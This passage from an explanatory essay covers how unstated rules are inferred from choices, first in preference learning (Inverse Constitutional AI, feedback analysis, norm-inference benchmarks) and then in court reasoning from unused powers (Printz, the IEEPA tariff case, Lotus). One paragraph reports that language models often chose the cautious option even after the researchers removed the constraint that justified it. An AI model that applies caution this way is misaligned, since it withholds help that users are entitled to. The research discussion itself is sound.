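If people could read the rules behind a set of comparisons, they could check them for such mistakes. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to write out those rules. In constitutional AI, a training method, a language model judges answers according to a list of principles, or *constitution*. The inverse method works backwards from the judgements to the list.

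The program shows a language model one comparison at a time and has it propose principles that would explain the rater's choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to every comparison, and either picks the answer that fits the principle better or marks the principle as irrelevant. The program keeps the principles that lead to picks that best match the raters' choices.

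In one test, Findeis and colleagues reversed every judgement in a set of human comparisons, so that the answer people had rejected was marked as preferred. GPT-4o with no constitution agreed with only 27 per cent of the reversed judgements. With a constitution extracted from 65 of them, it agreed with 66 per cent of a separate set. The constitution's principles must have carried information about the reversed preferences, because GPT-4o disagreed with most of them without it.

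Findeis and colleagues state that a principle that matches the raters' choices may not be the one they used, and that several constitutions can fit the data equally well. Some of their constitutions included instructions for the judge to prefer wordy or redundant answers, which the raters probably never consciously intended. On about 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on anonymous answers, a principle favouring overly long answers applied to 97.1 per cent of pairs and matched the users' choice in 57.1 per cent of those.

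The method is also likely to miss a rule about doses. By default, it discards any principle relevant to fewer than 10 per cent of comparisons, and it ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones. Suppose doses appear in 20 of 1,000 comparisons and a ban predicts 18 of the 20 choices. The default threshold would discard the ban. Without the threshold, the ban's net score would be 16, while the principle favouring long answers would score about 138 at the Chatbot Arena rates. A weak habit that affects nearly every choice therefore ranks above a strict rule that seldom applies. This ranking makes sense for compressing a dataset, but it is a poor way to look for prohibitions.

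Even a correct list of principles may not determine which answer to choose. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, compared two ways of applying the same list. In the first, a language model read the whole list and chose an answer. In the second, each principle had one vote and the majority won. The two methods agreed on only 73 per cent of comparisons. The first matched the human choices 64.5 per cent of the time, and the second 60.7 per cent. Different language models also applied the principles differently. When two models both labelled a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73 per cent of the time, compared with about 81 per cent for one model applied twice.

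Clifford and colleagues then discarded weak principles early and used examples where borderline principles had failed to rewrite them. Agreement between the two ways of applying the list rose to 78 per cent, but the language model's agreement with human choices rose by only 1 percentage point.

Whether a ban works depends heavily on the choice of procedure. In a majority vote among 30 principles, "never give a dose" has one vote, and principles about detail and structure can easily outvote it. It works as a ban only if it takes priority over the others, which the list doesn't specify.

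### When a bias looks like a principle

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) start from the differences between answers rather than from a language model's guesses about why people chose one. They convert each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one list from the other. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that describes complicated data using a few features at a time, then finds 32 common ways in which the answers differ, with about four present in a typical pair. A language model describes each of these features in words, and a regression estimates how much each one changes an answer's chance of being chosen, after adjusting for length.

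Across seven datasets, the features achieved about 67 per cent of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. In a sample of raters' written explanations, 60 per cent matched at least one feature present in the pair, compared with 33 per cent for features chosen at random from those absent.

This kind of evidence can easily mislead. In a dataset called Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. That is a likelier explanation than a dislike of environmentalism or a rule against mentioning it, especially since 75 per cent of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn the penalty and apply it to a question about recycling.

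The same thing could have happened with the drug doses. If the doses mostly appeared in answers to people asking what a disease was, the raters may have rejected them as irrelevant, in which case they would welcome a dose in answer to "How much can I take?"

In the Chatbot Arena data, answers that refused a request were 31 percentage points less likely to win, and the winning answer was often unsafe. "Never refuse" describes these choices accurately, but few developers would want to adopt it. Extracting the rule was still useful because people could read it and reject it. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the relabelled data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 per cent to 46.2 per cent, where guessing would score 25 per cent, and its performance on other tests held up.

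Movva and colleagues also point out that a dataset can only measure preferences about things that differ between the answers. If no answer gives a dose, even a million raters' choices can't reveal a rule about doses. Two of the datasets both instructed raters to start conversations about values. In one, the answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. In the other, a single model wrote answers designed to express different values, so raters could choose between those values.

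Showing people the inferred rules and letting them make corrections sometimes improves the inference. Wojtowicz and colleagues had about 900 people choose between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. After each choice, some of them saw what the program had concluded about their tastes and could confirm or delete it. This feedback improved predictions of their other choices by 4.5 percentage points for the dilemmas. For films it made no significant difference, yet people still preferred the corrected descriptions. So a rater's agreement that "I reject doses because they are dangerous" is only moderate evidence that this is why they rejected them.

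Asking the trained language model to state its rules is even less promising, because a model can follow a rule it learned from examples without being able to write it down. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes models trained to avoid certain ingredients in recipes. Training on examples raised compliance from 4 to 90 per cent, while the models' ability to list the constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5.

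### Other kinds of choice

People also guide machines by correcting them, giving instructions or switching them off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (Implicit) Choice*, describe all of these with one formula. A person picks an option c from a set C, and

P(c) = e^(βr(ψ(c))) / Σ e^(βr(ψ(c′))), summing over every c′ in C

The function ψ maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. For a comparison, C contains two answers. For a demonstration, it contains every trajectory the person could have shown. When someone stands beside a robot with an off switch, C contains pressing the switch and leaving it alone, so the robot can also learn from the person leaving it alone.

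This lets the observer combine several kinds of evidence about one rule, but the observer has to know what was in C. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when the observer is wrong about C. Some errors did no harm on average, but others led the robot to believe the opposite of what it should have.

For example, suppose a rater dislikes doses by 4.4 points each and has to choose between an answer with one dose and an otherwise identical answer with two. The rater picks the single dose 98.8 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the records keep only the winning answer, and the observer assumes that the rater could have picked a version with no dose. A rater with this dislike would pick the single dose from those three options only 1.2 per cent of the time, so the observer will probably conclude that the rater likes an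 answer to include a dose. Keeping the rejected answer in the records prevents this mistake.

People can also reveal rules without giving any feedback. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, imagine a robot that enters a room and finds an unbroken vase in the most direct path across it. If the people who live there didn't care about the vase, they would probably have broken it by now. The robot's program calculates how people with each possible reward would have behaved before the robot arrived, and favours the rewards that make the present state of the room likely.

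Suppose walking straight through the vase saves 1 point of effort over walking around it. With β at 1, someone who doesn't care about the vase would go straight through on 73 per cent of trips, so the vase would have about 1 chance in 700 of surviving five trips. If the vase arrived this morning and nobody has crossed the room since, its survival is no evidence that people care about it. The robot therefore needs to know roughly how long people have been using the room. It also learns almost nothing from a vase in a corner, for the same reason that the courier's refusal of route D is no evidence about the tunnel.

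### Can language models make the inference themselves?

A language model working as an assistant will often see how a skilled person does a job without hearing all the rules. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that isolates whether a language model infers a rule from seeing an expert turn down a better option, though several tests come close.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts language models into simulated places such as a café, where the other characters follow an arbitrary hidden rule about where to walk, how to queue or which seats to take. A character who breaks the rule gets a red cross that everyone can see. After 200 steps, the researchers test whether the model can complete new tasks without breaking the rule. Claude Opus 5 did so in 55.3 per cent of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose to 90.7 per cent when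 it was told the rule, so most of its difficulty was in working out the rule.

The models' beliefs about the rule improved most after they had broken it themselves, less after they saw others punished, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. The last result may not be a failure, because much compliant behaviour is what anyone would have done without a rule, and the test doesn't separate it from detours in which a character passed up a better option. But GPT-5.6 Sol did miss the easier half of constraint inference, which is that whatever law-abiding experts do must be allowed. It believed that nobody could go within six squares of a character from another group, watched other characters make 173 such moves without punishment, and gave up the belief only after it was penalised itself.

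Training a small model on some rules raised its score on new rules of the same kind from 0 to 13.7 per cent, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could learn household habits, such as where someone keeps food, from three demonstrations. It counted the changes needed to correct each model's plan. For habits about handling and storing things, GPT-5.5's plans needed an average of 6.07 changes when it planned directly from the demonstrations, 2.41 when it first stated the habit in words, and 0.14 when the researchers told it the habit. The models could follow these habits almost perfectly but had trouble discovering them. The demonstrations show what the person did, but they don't establish that another way would have been better on a known measure.

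*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) does vary which options are open. A language model infers which food someone likes from their walk towards one of several restaurants, some of which are closed. Walking past a restaurant is evidence of the person's taste only if the restaurant is open. This is very close to the reasoning about the courier, but the model infers a preference rather than a rule.

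Other tests involve unstated rules but no expert. In *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), the best of 16 models satisfied users' unstated requirements in 48.3 per cent of 205 scenarios. The models could discover these requirements by exploring their surroundings, so success wouldn't show that they can learn from somebody's choices.

A direct test would need paired cases, in which some experts refuse an option that is better on the stated measure and others refuse one that is worse. A model that understands the inference would suspect an unstated rule only in the first case. If every expert in the test were following a rule, a model that always suspects one would look equally good. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, most language models recommended walking, although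 the car has to be there. On other questions, models gave the right answer simply because they favoured the cautious option, and they gave the same answer after the researchers removed the constraint that justified it.

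## The same inference in legal reasoning

Lawyers also infer rules from options that someone in authority did not take. For example, a court may have ruled for one side despite good reasons to rule for the other, or a legislature may have left a useful power unused for two hundred years. Someone who later decides a similar case may conclude that a rule explains the choice, and will face many of the same questions as the courier's observer.

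### What an earlier decision ranks

In common-law countries, including England and the United States, courts normally have to follow *precedents*, the earlier decisions of higher courts. A precedent settles one dispute between two parties, so a later court has to work out what it means for everyone else.

Suppose a customer sues a courier firm over a ruined parcel. The courier left the parcel, which had a "fragile" label, out in the rain. Both facts favour the customer. But the customer had packed the parcel badly, which favours the firm. The court orders the firm to pay.

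A later court learns most from the outcome this court rejected. The bad packing was a reason to rule for the firm, but the court ruled for the customer, so it must have found the customer's reasons stronger. If the packing had been perfect, the ruling against the firm would show nothing about how much bad packing matters. The courier's refusal of route D was uninformative for a similar reason.

The philosopher John Horty has formalised two models of this reasoning. Both treat a case as a set of *factors*, facts that each favour one side. Let R stand for the rain, F for the fragile label and B for the bad packing.

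The *result model* uses only the facts and the outcome. The court ranked everything on the winner's side above everything on the loser's side:

{F, R} > {B}

The decision binds a later court only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. The new case must have every factor that favoured that side in the first case, and no additional factor that favours the other side.

The *reason model* also uses the reason the court gave. Suppose the judge wrote that the firm had to pay because the courier left the parcel in the rain, and didn't rely on the label. Then the ranking is

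{R} > {B}

and any set of factors that includes R also outranks B. A later court may not give a decision that implies the opposite ranking.

The two models differ in which later cases they settle. In the last row, the customer had also chosen the cheapest service, which came without insurance.

| Later case | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and label against bad packing | Customer must win | Customer must win |
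| Rain against bad packing | Either may win | Customer must win |
| Label against bad packing | Either may win | Either may win |
| Rain and label against bad packing and cheapest service | Either may win | Either may win, but the firm can't win on bad packing alone |

In the last case, the court could *distinguish* the precedent, which means pointing to a difference that justifies another outcome. It could rule for the firm on the ground that the customer had gone without insurance. Under the reason model, it could not give the packing as its reason, since that would rank B above R. The precedent therefore works as a rule with exceptions that nobody has listed yet, which philosophers call a *defeasible* rule.

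Some legal theorists think a precedent requires later courts to disregard the loser's reasons, not just rank them below the winner's. Suppose a second precedent holds that leaving a parcel in the rain also beats the customer's choice of the cheapest service. A third case then has rain on one side, and bad packing and the cheapest service on the other. If precedents only rank reasons, the court may decide that the firm's two reasons together outweigh the rain. But if the court must disregard each of those reasons, the firm has none left and the customer wins. The two views differ much as a penalty differs from a constraint.

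### Stated reasons and bare results

Lawyers can infer more from each precedent with the reason model, but they have to identify the reason correctly. Judges often write more than the decision needs, so lawyers separate the *ratio decidendi*, the reasoning on which the decision rests, from *obiter dicta*, the unnecessary remarks. Only the ratio is binding. *Formalism and State Sovereignty in Printz v United States* (Gold, 1998) quotes Chief Justice William Rehnquist as saying that US Supreme Court justices are bound by the result of an earlier opinion and by the parts of it necessary to that result.

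People can disagree about which facts were necessary to a decision. A later court that wants to rule against the customer could argue that the parcel judge relied on the label, and restate the reason as {F, R}. If courts may always narrow an earlier reason until it includes every fact on the winner's side, the reason model gives the same answers as the result model. Stated reasons constrain later courts more than the result alone does only if there are limits on how those courts can restate them.

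According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, philosophers have reached no consensus on why arguments of this kind have rational force, or even on whether they do. The courier's observer can justify the inference because the courier probably knows the town. But a lower court often has to follow a precedent even when it thinks the earlier court was wrong, so expertise can't be the whole explanation in law.

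### A power Congress never used

An observer can also infer a rule from a long record of restraint. The best-known American example concerns background checks on handgun buyers. The Brady Act of 1993 required local police chiefs, until a national system was ready, to make a reasonable effort to check each buyer within five business days. Two of them, from Montana and Arizona, objected that Congress had no power to give them orders.

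The US Supreme Court agreed with them by five votes to four in *Printz v. United States* (1997). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that no constitutional text answered the precise question, so the Court had to look at history, the structure of the Constitution and its own earlier cases. On history, he reasoned that if earlier Congresses had avoided using "this highly attractive power", there would be reason to believe that "the power was thought not to exist".

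The power was attractive because it would have let Congress enforce its laws for free, using officers the states were already paying. Scalia's most telling example dates from 1789, when the new federal government needed somewhere to keep its prisoners. Congress recommended that state legislatures pass laws requiring their jailers to take them, rather than ordering the jailers itself. It also offered to pay 50 cents a month for each prisoner. When Georgia refused, Congress authorised the federal marshal to rent a temporary jail.

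Scalia also compared this restraint with how Congress treated state courts. Early statutes gave state judges several federal jobs, such as recording applications for citizenship and deciding whether a ship was fit to sail, though some of these statutes may have applied only where a state had agreed. He found no comparable orders to state executive officers, apart from a 1793 law on handing over fugitives, which carried out a duty the Constitution imposes. This is like finding that the courier uses the steep churchyard path but never the steep park path. Congress was evidently willing to use state officials, so its restraint towards executive officers needs a more specific explanation.

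The pattern continued in 1882, when an immigration law let the Treasury make contracts with state officers. During the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson asked state governors to help run the draft, although the law arguably let him compel them.

But Scalia wrote in the same opinion that the states and the federal government often helped each other voluntarily in the early years. Congress had little need to command people who would do the work if asked, so we can't infer from most of its requests whether it thought it could give orders. Georgia's refusal is much better evidence, because a command would then have been useful, but it is only one case and the sum at stake was small.

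Even the majority treated this history as suggestive but not conclusive. It relied more on the structure of the Constitution and on the Court's precedents, especially a 1992 case that barred Congress from ordering state legislatures to pass laws.

Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, called the argument from non-use "misguided in principle and in fact". The Court had often treated what early Congresses did as evidence of what the Constitution allows. Stevens objected that it had never treated their failure to use an authority as a reason to think the authority didn't exist. Doing so, he argued, would threaten much of the modern law on Congress's power over commerce. He also relied on Alexander Hamilton's statement in *The Federalist*, essays written to win support for the Constitution, that the new government would be able "to employ the ordinary magistracy" of each state. Scalia replied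 that Hamilton was assuming the states would consent.

### From power plants to tariffs

In *Printz* the unused power belonged to Congress. The Court has since applied the argument to presidents and federal agencies, which have only the powers that the Constitution or a statute gives them. It does so mainly under the *major questions doctrine*, which requires clear permission from Congress before the executive can use a statute to do something of vast economic or political importance.

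In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had claimed that its power to set the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants let it push the whole country away from coal. The Court disagreed, partly because the agency had never read the provision so broadly before. It repeated a principle it had set out in 1941, that when general words might confer a power, a failure to assert that power matters if the failure comes from "those who presumably would be alert to exercise it". This condition assumes that the expert, here the agency, knew the option was there and wanted to take it.

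The largest test was over tariffs. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 gives a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat many powers, including the power to "regulate" imports, but it never mentions tariffs. In 2025 President Donald Trump used it to put duties of at least 10 per cent on goods from all trading partners, and the total rate on most Chinese goods briefly reached 145 per cent. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs.

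No president had used IEEPA for a tariff before, and the justices gave this fact very different weights.

| Opinion | Support | Weight given to past non-use |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, on major questions | Three justices | "Telling", together with the breadth of the power claimed |
| Roberts, on the words of the Act | Six justices | Strong evidence that the power doesn't exist |
| Gorsuch, concurring | Himself | Strong evidence that the president was using an old law in a new way |
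| Kagan, concurring | Three justices | Supports a conclusion already clear from the text and from other tariff laws |
| Kavanaugh, dissenting | Three justices | Very little |

There is good reason to treat this as a forgone better option. Presidents imposed tariffs during those years, on goods from car tyres to washing machines, but always under other laws that are harder to use. One caps the rate at 15 per cent and the duration at 150 days. Others require investigations, public hearings or consultation with the country concerned. If IEEPA had allowed tariffs, a president could have avoided these restrictions by declaring an emergency.

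Gorsuch added that the Act was in constant use. Since 1990, presidents have issued about 4.5 orders a year that cite it, or more than 150 by the end of 2024. Most of these orders are probably irrelevant, because a president who wants to freeze a terrorist group's bank accounts doesn't need a tariff. Only the occasions when a president wanted a tariff and chose a more difficult law count as refusals. But the orders do show that presidents and their lawyers knew the Act well.

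Justice Brett Kavanaugh questioned whether earlier presidents had been able to use IEEPA for tariffs. The Act applies only when there is an "unusual and extraordinary" threat from abroad, and he thought recent presidents had rarely faced an emergency that a tariff would help with. He wrote that the Act wasn't a "use-it-or-lose-it" source of power. This is a fair point about car tyres, which hardly amount to a national emergency. It is weaker against the government's theory that "large and persistent" trade deficits were emergency enough, because earlier presidents had trade deficits too.

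### One episode, two explanations

The closest thing to an earlier use came in 1971, when President Richard Nixon put a 10 per cent tariff on most imports. IEEPA didn't exist yet, but its predecessor, the Trading with the Enemy Act, had the same words about regulating imports. Nixon's proclamation cited two ordinary tariff laws, and government lawyers relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act only after importers sued. An appeals court accepted their argument in 1975.

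Nixon himself at first rejected the idea of relying on the law. Gorsuch mentioned this initial rejection in arguing that presidents had never consistently claimed this power. Kavanaugh argued instead that Nixon avoided the law because its name might have suggested that America's allies were enemies. If Kavanaugh is right, Nixon's choice was diplomatic and is not evidence of what he thought the law allowed.

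The episode also makes it less likely that later presidents simply overlooked the possibility of using IEEPA to impose tariffs, since after 1975 their trade advisers could not easily have missed the idea that "regulate" might cover them. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that, as far as anyone had suggested, none of the eight presidents between 1977 and 2024 had even considered using IEEPA this way. She meant this to strengthen her point, but it could weaken it, because a president who never considered the option didn't refuse it.

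It also matters whether the eight presidents decided independently. Suppose each president who believed the power existed had a 30 per cent chance of using it at least once. If all eight believed in it and decided independently, there would be about a 6 per cent chance that none of them used it. Non-use would then be about 17 times as likely if they thought the power didn't exist. If each president instead followed the practice he inherited, the eight are closer to one decision, and the ratio falls to about 1.4 to 1. The 30 per cent is invented, but any judge who calls non-use "strong evidence" is making some assumption of this kind.

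Even a ratio of 17 to 1 would be direct evidence only of what presidents believed. In *Printz*, Scalia wrote only that avoidance suggests a power was *thought* not to exist. The majority in *Learning Resources* called it strong evidence that the power does *not* exist. To get from the first claim to the second, we have to assume that the presidents were right about the law. This assumption has some support, because presidents usually read their own powers generously and are easier to trust when they claim less.

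Kavanaugh also distinguished leaving a power unused from denying that one has it. In an earlier major questions case, the Food and Drug Administration had repeatedly said it had no authority over tobacco before it tried to regulate cigarettes. But as far as the briefs showed, no administration had ever said that IEEPA excluded tariffs. A denial is better evidence than disuse because it rules out the possibility that the agency was busy with something else.

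Both sides also drew conclusions from words Congress did not use. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that if Congress had wanted to allow tariffs, it would have said "duty" or something similar, as it did in its other tariff laws. Kavanaugh argued that if Congress had wanted to exclude tariffs, it would have dropped or qualified the phrase about regulating imports, since a court had just read it to cover Nixon's tariff. Both arguments treat the missing words as a choice, so neither works if the members of Congress weren't thinking about tariffs when they voted.

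### Why a power may lie idle

Nine years before the tariff decision, Litman (2017), in *Debunking Antinovelty*, attacked the idea that a new kind of federal law is suspect because it is new. She found that every justice then on the Supreme Court had signed on to the idea within the previous six years. Many appeals courts had also adopted it, and two had used it when striking down federal laws. Litman traced the idea to an observation the Court made when distinguishing one statute from others. Only later did it become a reason for doubting that a statute was constitutional.

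She criticizes the inference from novelty to a breach of federalism or the separation of powers. That inference is fragile because Congress may leave a power unused for other reasons. It may not need the power, as when states were willing to hold federal prisoners. The power may be unpopular. Opponents of the Constitution were already warning in 1787 of a "swarm" of federal tax collectors, and voters might have disliked federal orders to their local sheriff just as much. Or nobody may have thought of using the power, perhaps because the problem is new. In 2022 the Court counted it against a workplace safety agency that it had never adopted a broad public health measure like its COVID-19 vaccine mandate in half a century, although COVID-19 had existed for only a small part of that time.

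If novelty were enough to invalidate a law, Congress could never safely use any power for the first time. Defenders of the argument can answer that they rely on more than novelty, since *Printz* required the power to be highly attractive and the 1941 principle required an official who would have been alert to it. These conditions answer part of the objection, but only when a court checks them. In practice, it is much easier to show that something is unprecedented than to show that somebody wanted to do it earlier and held back.

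The objection also seems stronger for Congress than for a president. A bill can fail because the two chambers disagree, because time runs out or because the president threatens a veto, so the absence of a law is weak evidence of what Congress thought it could do. A president can impose a tariff with a signature. Litman was writing about statutes, so her criticism applies only partly to the tariff case.

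### When states hold back

International lawyers face a version of this problem whenever they look for a rule of *customary international law*, which can bind states even where there is no treaty. Such a rule requires both a general practice among states and acceptance of that practice as law, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. States that do something only out of courtesy or convenience are free to stop.

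The leading case on restraint arose in 1926, when a French steamship, the *Lotus*, hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and eight Turkish sailors and passengers died. Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France argued that only the country whose flag the ship flew could prosecute him, and pointed out that other countries had rarely brought such cases.

The Permanent Court of International Justice rejected the argument in 1927. The court reasoned that even if prosecutions were as rare as France said, this would show only that states had often abstained from prosecuting, not that they felt obliged to abstain. Abstention could create a custom only if states were conscious of a duty to abstain.

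In *Printz*, Scalia, writing for the majority, was willing to infer a belief about the law from restraint alone, as long as the unused power was attractive. The international court in *Lotus* wanted separate evidence of the belief. Part of the difference is that the courts started from different presumptions, or priors. The federal government has only the powers the Constitution gives it, so anyone defending a new use of federal power already has to show that the Constitution allows it. The *Lotus* court instead presumed that sovereign states are free to act unless a rule stops them.

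The same question came up over nuclear weapons in 1996, when the International Court of Justice, the successor to the *Lotus* court, gave the UN General Assembly an advisory opinion on whether using them could ever be lawful. Some states argued that fifty years without their use showed that a rule against it had formed. States that relied on nuclear deterrence answered that they had always reserved the right to use the weapons, and that nobody had done so because the circumstances that might justify it had fortunately not arisen.

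The court found that states were profoundly divided over what fifty years without the use of nuclear weapons meant, so it couldn't find the necessary *opinio juris*. It based its main conclusion on the laws of war instead, finding that using nuclear weapons would generally be illegal. It could not say whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

The non-use argument was also weak because, for much of the period, a state that used a nuclear weapon risked a nuclear attack in return, which was reason enough to hold back without any rule. Fifty years of avoiding a disastrous option are poor evidence of a ban, just as the robot's failure to move up and to the left was poor evidence of one in Scobee and Sastry's grid. Better evidence would come from cases where a state could have gained from using the weapon and had little to fear.

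The International Law Commission, a body of lawyers that works for the UN General Assembly, later gave guidance on this in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). Inaction can count as practice, but only if the state consciously refrains from acting, and nobody may simply assume that it did.

The conclusions deal separately with a state's silence about what *other* states do. A state's failure to react over time can be evidence that it accepts a practice as law, provided that it was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. If the park keeper watches couriers ride through every day and never objects, the couriers may fairly conclude that the park is open. They couldn't conclude this if the keeper had been ill all month or had no way of stopping them.

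During the drafting, one government's delegation called for extreme caution in reading silence as agreement, because poorer states may lack the means to respond to everything that others do. If a large foreign ministry protests every unwelcome practice and a small one protests hardly any, an observer who reads silence as agreement will systematically overestimate how often small states agree with large ones.

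### Comparing the premises

Courts rely on much the same premises as the robotics researchers, but they check different ones.

| | Was the option attractive? | Was it open and known? | What linked the restraint to a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to state officers | Yes, because the labour was free | Probably, since Congress gave state courts federal work | Congress asked and paid when it could have tried commanding |
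| Tariffs under IEEPA | Yes, because other laws had caps and procedures | Known since the 1970s, but open only in an emergency | Presidents chose harder routes to the same end |
| Prosecutions after collisions at sea | Unclear | In principle | Nothing the court accepted |
| Use of nuclear weapons | Rarely, given the risk of retaliation | Yes, for states that had them | States disagreed about the reason |

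The American cases look more like constraint inference, because they treat the refusal of an option that seems better as the evidence. By the standard of the *Lotus* case, an observer could not conclude from the courier's trips alone that the park was closed, because the trips don't show whether the courier felt any duty to avoid it. The machine-learning methods don't distinguish duties from other constraints, so they treat a weak engine and a speed limit alike.

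The reason for an expert's restraint often makes no difference for a robot, as long as the inferred limit prevents problems, but in law it decides the case. A state that has avoided something for fifty years may lawfully do it tomorrow if it held back out of prudence, but not if it did so out of duty.

In both fields, habit or ignorance can also explain why someone passed up a better option, and courts have fewer ways to account for this. Researchers can change the reward and rerun the simulation, but a judge can't test whether Nixon would have acted differently in 1971 if the statute had had another name. The best substitute is a comparison that history happens to provide, such as Georgia's refusal to hold federal prisoners.

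### Where the likeness ends

Unlike a courier, who leaves only a trail, a court publishes its reasons, which run to well over a hundred pages in the tariff case. Legislatures leave explanations too. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought her colleagues were speculating needlessly about what Congress would have wanted, since committee reports from 1941 and 1977 described what it did want, which was a power to control or freeze foreign property. Consulting these reports is like asking the courier, and it has the same drawback, since people may write them to persuade. Roberts and Kavanaugh both declined to use them to settle what the Act means.

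Judges also disagree in public, and they can agree on a result while disagreeing on the reason. Six justices in *Learning Resources* held that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs, but only three of them relied on the major questions doctrine. Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary reading of the statute was enough. Gorsuch argued at length that Kagan was in fact applying the doctrine, which she denied. A later court can therefore see which reasoning had six votes and which had three, whereas a reward model trained on pooled choices would receive only the six votes for the result.

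The most important difference is that courts make rules as well as follow them. An observer who wrongly infers that the park is closed doesn't close it. But if the Supreme Court wrongly infers from fifty years of non-use that presidents lack a power, its inference becomes part of the evidence for the next case, and presidents lack the power in practice until the Court overrules itself or Congress passes a new law.

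The people being observed know that others draw inferences from what they don't do, and they can adjust. A government that expects courts to treat its failure to use a power as evidence that it lacks that power has a reason to use it occasionally just to keep it, or to announce that it is choosing not to use it. States with nuclear weapons did the latter for decades.

States can also change a rule after a court has found it. A 1958 treaty on the high seas allowed only the ship's flag state or the accused person's own country to prosecute after a collision. For the countries that joined, this was close to the rule France had failed to prove in the *Lotus* case.
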